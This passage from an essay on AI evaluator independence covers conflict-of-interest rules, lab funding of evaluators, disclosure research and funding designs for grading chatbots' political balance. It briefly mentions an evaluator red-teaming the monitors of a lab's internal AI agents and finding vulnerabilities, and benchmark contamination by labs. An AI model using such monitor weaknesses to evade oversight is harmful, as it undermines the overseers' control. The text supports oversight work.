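Some of its conditions concern the work itself. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators need at least to be able to put open-ended questions to a model, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be open about their methods. A company that grades public chatbots for balance can easily meet the access condition, but one that grades unreleased models depends on the lab for access.

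Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A lab that owned the evaluator would clearly break this rule, but one that owned no shares and supplied 40% of the evaluator's revenue could argue that it had influence, not control.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the standard also covers payment that depends on the findings. A flat fee avoids the obvious version of this problem. But if a lab pays $100,000 this year and will renew only after a good grade, next year's fee depends on the findings even though the contract doesn't mention them.

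Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that the company under test or its competitors hold in the evaluator. They must also disclose whether any staff on the evaluation also work for those companies. The rules on direct shareholdings extend to spouses, partners and dependants. Evaluators answer a checklist on these points and can publish it with their report.

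Under these rules, Forum AI would have had to disclose the Perplexity fund's stake alongside the NewsBench results, though AEF-1 would not have prevented the investment.

### The September 2026 letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside labs. The open letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its five conditions are mainly meant to address safety risks, but most would also make sense for grading judgment or balance.

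The first condition is independence. Labs may not own or govern the evaluator, pay it according to its findings or have "other significant commercial business" with it. The word "other" seems to allow a lab to pay for the evaluation itself. The condition would probably rule out Forum AI as an embedded evaluator at any lab that bought much training data from it, and Arena at the labs that buy its private analyses. It could also keep Artificial Analysis from embedding staff in labs that buy its private tests, although the head of Artificial Analysis signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did the head of Vals AI, another company that tests models commercially.

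The second condition is that labs bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. This suits subjective qualities well, because a single score hides disagreement. Under the third, evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Labs may remove material only temporarily and only to protect specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The fourth protects evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The fifth gives evaluators the same access as a lab's own senior risk staff.

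Even a limited right to remove material can leave readers with little to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether the report's findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

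A lab can also influence how an assessment is worded. In a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it was working under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit its draft before METR approved the final text. METR also listed what Anthropic had supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. Readers would not have learned from the word "unpaid" alone that much of the evidence came from the company being assessed.

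### Transluce's policy as a worked example

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, publishes more about its income than most evaluators of its kind need to. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, reports that 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from personal donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from personal donations by Anthropic employees. Labs themselves gave it nothing, and all the donations were unrestricted. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations, although the policy allows them if both Transluce and the lab disclose the payment.

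This information helps readers judge specific findings as well as Transluce in general. Someone comparing its findings on Claude and ChatGPT knows that Anthropic's staff gave it more than five times as much as OpenAI's did. How much this matters depends on the number of donors, which the policy doesn't give. If 40 employees each supplied 0.8% of revenue, none of them would have much influence, but a single donor who supplied the whole 32% could threaten the organisation's budget by no longer giving.

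Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it owns no shares in labs. It discloses free resources, such as computing credits, in the research that uses them. Staff must report potential conflicts. Nobody may evaluate a lab's systems if they work for that lab or have a significant financial interest in it, personally or through a partner or dependant. This minimum rule does not stop someone with a large stake in Anthropic from evaluating OpenAI, even though that person could gain if OpenAI did badly. However, when Transluce publishes findings, it discloses whether it has received money from immediate competitors of the lab being evaluated or from their employees.

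The 38% total also depends on Transluce's definition of a lab employee, which includes only donors who worked at a lab when they donated. The 32% would exclude both someone who left Anthropic in June, kept their shares and donated in July, and an early investor who had never worked at a lab. The policy also doesn't cover unpublished results, so readers cannot tell whether Transluce ran evaluations that it never reported.

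### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that rules like these give the appearance of independence without the substance. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if evaluators of oil companies had similar ties to the oil industry. He built his map of the connections largely with AI and asked readers to correct it. The map shows ties but doesn't show that they altered any findings. But the test he applies, which comes from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

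People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then looked for gaps in the standard in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on December 3. The forum does not appear to have published a reply to it.

Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist's question about employment is too narrow. It covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the company under test or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month or has a job offer from the company can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous four years. Bak-Coleman names a former OpenAI employee who worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who helped write a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

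Bak-Coleman's example of a job offer is more complicated. One evaluator on METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. But his source for the talks is METR's own disclosure in the same report. Section 2.4 of the standard also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which plainly include a possible job at the company under test. The standard covers the problem in principle, but its checklist would let a less careful evaluator miss it. The evaluator also stayed on the team despite the disclosure, whereas a recusal rule for anyone in job talks would have removed the conflict.

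Bak-Coleman also notes that section 2.2 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Its rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls the company. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that ground. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

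Relatives and friends are harder to cover. Bak-Coleman imagines a lab co-founder who gives his shares to his sister, starts an evaluation company and then grades the lab, which she still runs. A rule about spouses and dependants would not cover her, though the general duty to disclose might. No form can list every friendship, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators as well, to keep them from growing too close to the people they assess.

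Bak-Coleman's criticism about donors is largely correct on the wording he cites. AEF-1 deals with control by the company under test and with stakes in the evaluator, which leaves out a donor who owns shares in a lab. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some wealthy donors have already moved their shares into charities, and answers that the public's trust depends on the whole structure, not on individual motives. Evaluators can also still depend on the lab's share price after such a transfer. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of a lab's shares and gives away 5% of its assets a year. If the shares lose half their value, its annual giving falls from $50 million to $25 million, and the evaluators it funds may lose grants even though nobody was seeking personal profit.

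In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A further $40 billion a year from Coefficient Giving depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. One critical evaluation would rarely move a lab's share price much, so this pressure is probably weaker than the fear of losing a paying customer. Some of these donors also give because they worry about AI, and may want evaluators to be harsh.

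The most serious gap is evaluators' dependence on labs for future access, because more disclosure would not remove it. An evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about this one, whatever the terms of the current contract. Adan and colleagues describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry for resources. AEF-1 covers whether a particular evaluation met its conditions, so it does little to constrain what a lab does afterwards. The September letter calls on labs not to retaliate and to keep evaluators funded, but its signatories cannot make a lab invite anyone back. Evaluators could at least publish a record of which labs had given them early access and when each lab stopped.

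### What Arena and Forum AI disclose

Few people who see Arena's rankings or the NewsBench headline would learn everything on the list. The table compares Arena's and Forum AI's public disclosures with Transluce's policy. The Forum AI entries draw on the NewsBench announcement, the company's other posts and press reports.

| What a reader needs to know | Transluce | Arena | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
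| Who paid for the grade | No paid evaluations so far | Public models ranked free; labs pay for other tests | Not stated for NewsBench |
| Revenue from rated parties | None from labs; 38% from staff of two labs in 2025 | Total revenue known, labs' share not | Not stated |
| Investors' ties | Nonprofit; owns no shares in labs | Main investors named | Perplexity's fund, according to Axios |
| Free access or resources | Disclosed in the research that uses them | Pays many model providers for access | Not stated for NewsBench |
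| Review or veto by labs | No editorial control for funders | None over public models; labs can withdraw unreleased ones | Not stated for NewsBench |
| Unpublished results | No rule in its policy | Private scores stay private; number of variants not shown | Not stated |
| Training data or other sales to labs | No revenue from labs in 2025 | Shares conversations with labs and sells analysis | Offers training data; buyers not named |

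Arena is fairly open about its rules but much less open about its money. Readers can find out that labs may test several private variants, but not how many a particular lab tested or what it paid in a given year. Arena's investors are public, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn that one of them, Lightspeed, also backs Anthropic.

Forum AI says NewsBench is the largest independent assessment of AI on news that it knows of, but its announcement names no clients, investors or source of funding. The announcement refers readers to a white paper for the full methodology, but most people who saw only the headline would miss any disclosure there.

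The omission is awkward because NewsBench judges chatbots partly by their sources. It found that over 45% of responses cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or consulting firm, and warned that it is risky for chatbots to take material on public policy from "interested parties". Two chatbots, for example, used an online ammunition seller as a source on liberals' views of gun regulations. By the same reasoning, a company that grades chatbots should tell readers if it hopes to sell to labs and its investors include a rival chatbot maker's fund.

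In its post on choosing experts, Forum AI says that the panel's work produces material that can train better models, but it does not say whether any labs buy it. The company could answer most of the questions in the table in one paragraph, and it would have a commercial reason to do so if no lab had paid for any of NewsBench.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Don Moore, who led the experiments on auditors, tested this with Cain and Loewenstein in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely suggested a value to each participant. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

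Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when participants did not know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew were more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice instead of about $3 below it. But the advice they received was $4 higher, so their average guess was still higher, at about $18 compared with $17.

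The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, and because they feel that a warning has made exaggeration fair. An evaluator might likewise reason that readers who know labs are its customers can judge a generous grade for themselves. Most readers could not, because they would know that a conflict exists but not how many points to subtract.

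Students guessing the value of coins are in a very different situation from a company that publishes grades for years, and later experiments gave mixed results. *Disclosing conflicts of interest* (Koch and Schmidt, 2010) found that the harmful effect of disclosure weakened once participants had experience and advisers could build a reputation. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports the result stated in its title. These studies suggest that disclosure will not reliably make grades worse, but they give little reason to expect it to remove bias.

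In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that having to disclose a conflict of interest made advice more biased when advisers could not avoid the conflict, and less biased when they could. Many of those who had the choice avoided the conflict so that they would have nothing to disclose.

Evaluators of AI models have both avoidable and unavoidable conflicts of interest. Forum AI could decline investment from a chatbot company, and its experts could sell their shares. Having to print those ties beside every grade might persuade them to do so. Transluce's statement that it has done no paid evaluations already works as an advertisement. But a startup that earns most of its income from labs cannot give up those customers just to improve a disclosure form, and disclosing the payments would not remove its incentive to please the labs.

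## Changing who pays and who chooses

Changing an evaluator's incentives requires changing who pays it or who picks it. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, it said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its team will attack the models to find weaknesses, check whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. These tests concern safety, not political balance. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

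Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). The $2 billion in the headline combines both companies' spending and does not show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly because no funding pool or government scheme exists yet.

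Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Anthropic made available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt Claude. If the evaluation brought it $100 million a year and consulting on Claude $1 billion, a damning report that cut the consulting by 10% would cost Accenture as much as losing the whole evaluation contract.

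Accenture's size gives it some protection. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3% of that. It also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If customers lost faith in Claude, Accenture could sell them a rival's models, but it would still prefer them to think that AI is safe enough to buy.

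The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the day Anthropic announced the deal. Accenture fails the letter's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with the lab. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the lab's own test, which is that evaluators should hold no shares in the lab and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably passes the financial part, but its operational independence is debatable because so many of its programmers use Anthropic's tools.

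The best argument for going ahead is that a law or a common pool could take years, while labs release new models every few months. Embedded evaluators can also find things that outsiders can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Accenture can hire quickly and knows how businesses use AI, and a future pool could employ the people Accenture trains.

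The main objection is that temporary arrangements tend to last. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns against letting evaluation on the labs' terms become normal. A lab that has a respectable evaluator on its premises has less reason to support a law that would take away its choice of evaluator. The lack of a pool also explains why Anthropic had to pay, but not why it had to choose the evaluator, let alone choose a business partner. It could have put the money in a trust and let the trustees choose.

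Anthropic also gave METR employee-like access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff now work at Anthropic and can publish their findings without the company's approval. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The right to publish protects METR's current report, but Anthropic could still deny it access later.

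### Five alternatives

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the contract | New bias | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of models pay | Each subscriber | Each subscriber | Towards what large buyers care about | Mostly businesses |
| Levy on labs | Fund administrator | Fund administrator | Towards the administrator's views and tests that are easy for every lab | Labs, and their customers through prices |
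| Government funding | An agency | The agency or legislature | Towards the governing party's definitions | Taxpayers |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor, when a grant ends | Towards the donor's causes and social circle | Donors |
| Assignment by a third party | The assigning body | The assigning body | Towards whoever that body considers qualified | Labs, unless someone else agrees to pay |

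**Payment by users** works if enough of them subscribe. An evaluator that costs $2 million a year to run would need 200 businesses paying $10,000 each, and no single subscriber could threaten it by leaving. But it would have to keep most results private, or businesses would read them without paying. It would also test what its subscribers worry about, and a bank cares much more about whether a chatbot misstates a fee than about whether it is fair about abortion.

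Kalkar and colleagues want the companies that build and sell AI to pay instead. These companies know the most about their products' risks but may spend too little on studying those risks. This argument also applies to balance. If a chatbot misleads millions of voters, much of the harm falls on people who never used it, so neither subscribers nor the lab would pay enough to prevent that harm.

**A levy on labs** is the plan that Kalkar and colleagues work out in most detail. It would pay for checks by independent verification organisations, which are licensed to test AI systems against set requirements. A law would make companies pay into a fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting a testing plan, and the administrator would judge its quality before looking at the price.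 A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

The administrator would pay as evaluators completed agreed stages of the work. It would pay nothing extra for a good result. It would also pay nothing extra for finding more failures, because that would tempt evaluators to exaggerate them. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. Some of the people who wrote the plan work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from such a fund.

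The precedents in the paper support only parts of this plan. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by the government's own staff. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board would eventually close if Meta stopped adding money. The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat is a closer match because it randomly assigned auditors and paid them from a central pool.

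Recent state laws do not go this far. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation, but it does not require any company to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law requires each developer to "retain a third party", as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, so labs will apparently still choose and pay their auditors.

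**Government funding** suits questions on which the parties broadly agree, such as whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Funding tests of political balance this way would let the party in power choose who judges how chatbots describe that party. Kalkar and colleagues say it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts and government pay caps. But they admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and leave the problem to further research. A government could more safely pay for repeat tests under several definitions of balance.

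**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator refuse labs' money. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls its grant money because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. But they also say independence requires being able to continue the work, which a grant guarantees only until it runs out. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. For an evaluator that grades balance, donors' politics would matter more than social ties. It could look for donors on both political sides and rely on none of them for so much of its budget that losing that donor would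 shut it down.

**Assignment by a third party** can be combined with any source of funding. It removes a lab's power to reward a lenient evaluator with more work, even if the lab still pays. The Senate approved this idea for credit ratings in 2010, but regulators never implemented it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a milder remedy of standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, but stricter rules would bind those organisations too.

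Gujarat could assign auditors at random because any competent auditor can sample emissions from a chimney. AI evaluators are more specialised, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee match them to each job, but the committee could then favour some evaluators unfairly. Choosing at random among the qualified evaluators would limit this.

### What suits safety audits but not grades of balance

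*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access to a lab's staff and systems, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. That makes sense for safety, because outsiders cannot see how a lab controls the AI agents it uses internally. Judging balance usually requires less access, because anyone can read a chatbot's answer about voter ID. An evaluator of balance who worked inside the lab would form friendships that could compromise their independence, and would learn little more about the answers. But if a government asks whether a developer deliberately built in partisan judgments, someone has to look at training instructions and internal messages.

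The paper also proposes a narrow right for labs to remove sensitive information, provided that the evaluator says whether the removals matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four labs, includes such a statement. Political answers from a public chatbot contain no secrets, so a lab needs no such right over a grade for balance. The paper also suggests that evaluators should eventually report serious unresolved dangers to a government body. Reporting political slant to a government body would invite officials to put pressure on speech they disliked.

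Official standards raise a similar problem. Having every safety auditor test for the same dangerous behaviour is useful, but an official standard for balance would impose one contested definition on every evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question, and would phase in requirements only as methods improve. Under that approach, it might be a long time before a grade for balance became compulsory.

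Other parts of the proposals would work well for grades of balance. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues would have findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A grade for balance could likewise expire when the lab changes the model or its system prompt.

### Safeguards that leave payment as it is

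An evaluator that still depends on labs can limit the damage by publishing every result, so that no lab can hide bad ones. But labs might then order fewer private tests and find fewer faults before release. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish how many unreleased versions it graded and how widely their scores varied, without describing the versions themselves.

An evaluator can also register each test in advance by publishing its definition, rubric, judge, settings and pass mark before seeing any answers. Medical researchers do this for clinical trials. Registration would expose an evaluator that loosened its rubric after a big customer did badly, but not one that had written a generous rubric from the start.

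An evaluator can register a test without revealing the questions by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of questions that changes if anyone edits the file. Because labs see the questions when their models answer them, the evaluator should also replace some every round. If a chatbot scores 92% on 2,000 old questions and 84% on 1,000 new ones of the same kind, the lab has probably trained on the old ones, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 1.3 points.

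Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or remedies to the companies they evaluate, as American law bans auditors from selling clients certain other services. A company like Forum AI would have to give up either grading labs or selling them training data. The ban would remove the temptation to grade a data customer leniently, but the evaluator would be smaller and might be more afraid of losing its remaining customers.

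Capping any one customer's share of revenue would reduce that dependence. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra checks when one publicly traded client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. Under a hard cap of 15%, five labs could supply at most 75% of an evaluator's income, and the evaluator would have to find the rest elsewhere. But a cap would not remove Accenture's conflict, which comes from its other business with Anthropic.

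Outsiders can also regrade a sample of answers. Honest graders often disagree about single answers, so outsiders should check whether the evaluator is more often lenient or harsh when it disagrees with them. If honest graders differ on 14% of answers, outsiders who regrade 1,000 should find the evaluator more lenient on about 70 and harsher on about 70. If the evaluator also wrongly passed 3% of the answers as a favour to a customer, it would be more lenient on about 100 and harsher on about 70. Strict outsiders would see the same pattern with an honest evaluator, so they should compare the results for customers' models with those for other labs' models. They would need about 2,700 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the favour.

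### A design for a bias evaluator

Suppose six labs agree to fund grading of their models' political balance without waiting for a law. Each pays a fixed sum into a trust every year for three years, and none can withdraw its money after a bad grade. The trustees draw two evaluators by lot from a list of qualified ones. One defines balance as presenting both sides, as Forum AI does, and the other as helping both sides equally, as Anthropic does. A lab can object to an evaluator only for a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Neither evaluator may sell labs data or advice during the contract or for a year afterwards.

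Each evaluator registers its method and publishes the fingerprint of 3,000 questions. It buys anonymous access to ten chatbots, six from labs that pay and four from labs that don't, and collects 30,000 answers. An AI judge grades all the answers without seeing the chatbots' names. Experts with different politics regrade 3,000 of the answers by hand, and the trustees add some obviously one-sided answers to check that the graders are paying attention.

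The labs then have two working days to point out factual mistakes, such as testing the wrong version. For every failure a lab contests, the evaluator also rechecks a randomly chosen pass, so corrections can lower a score as well as raise it. An outside panel regrades 2,700 answers from the paying labs' chatbots and 2,700 from the others.

The trustees publish a full report on a date they set at the start. It includes both evaluators' scores side by side, the AI judge's original scores, the outside panel's results and what each lab paid. No lab can delay the report or remove anything from it.

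At $100 an hour and ten minutes per answer, each round of hand grading costs $50,000 per evaluator, and the outside check costs another $90,000. Two evaluators each doing two rounds a year would bring the total to $560,000. With another $1.5 million for staff and administration, each lab would pay about $340,000 a year.

| Step | Support from other industries | Status for grades of balance |
|---|---|---|
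| Assignment by lot, pay from a pool and outside re-checks | Good: the Gujarat experiment, which tested them together | Untested where honest graders disagree |
| Trust that holds the contracts | Some: Meta's Oversight Board uses one, but it still depends on Meta's money | Untested |
| Ban on selling data or advice | Fairly good: raters in India favoured companies that bought other services | Untested |
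| Registering the test in advance | Some: clinical trials and antivirus tests | Untested with paying labs |
| Anonymous access | Good: Consumer Reports buys products this way | Easy for public chatbots, impossible for unreleased ones |
| Planted answers | Some: fake products exposed weak checks at Energy Star | Untested |
| Two definitions side by side | Little: investors can compare ESG ratings but often find them confusing | Untested |

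The main weakness is that labs join voluntarily. If two of the six declined to renew after three years, the other four would each have to pay about $515,000, and more might leave. Unlike a safety auditor who needs to work inside a lab, the evaluators could still grade the departed labs' public chatbots for as long as the money lasted.
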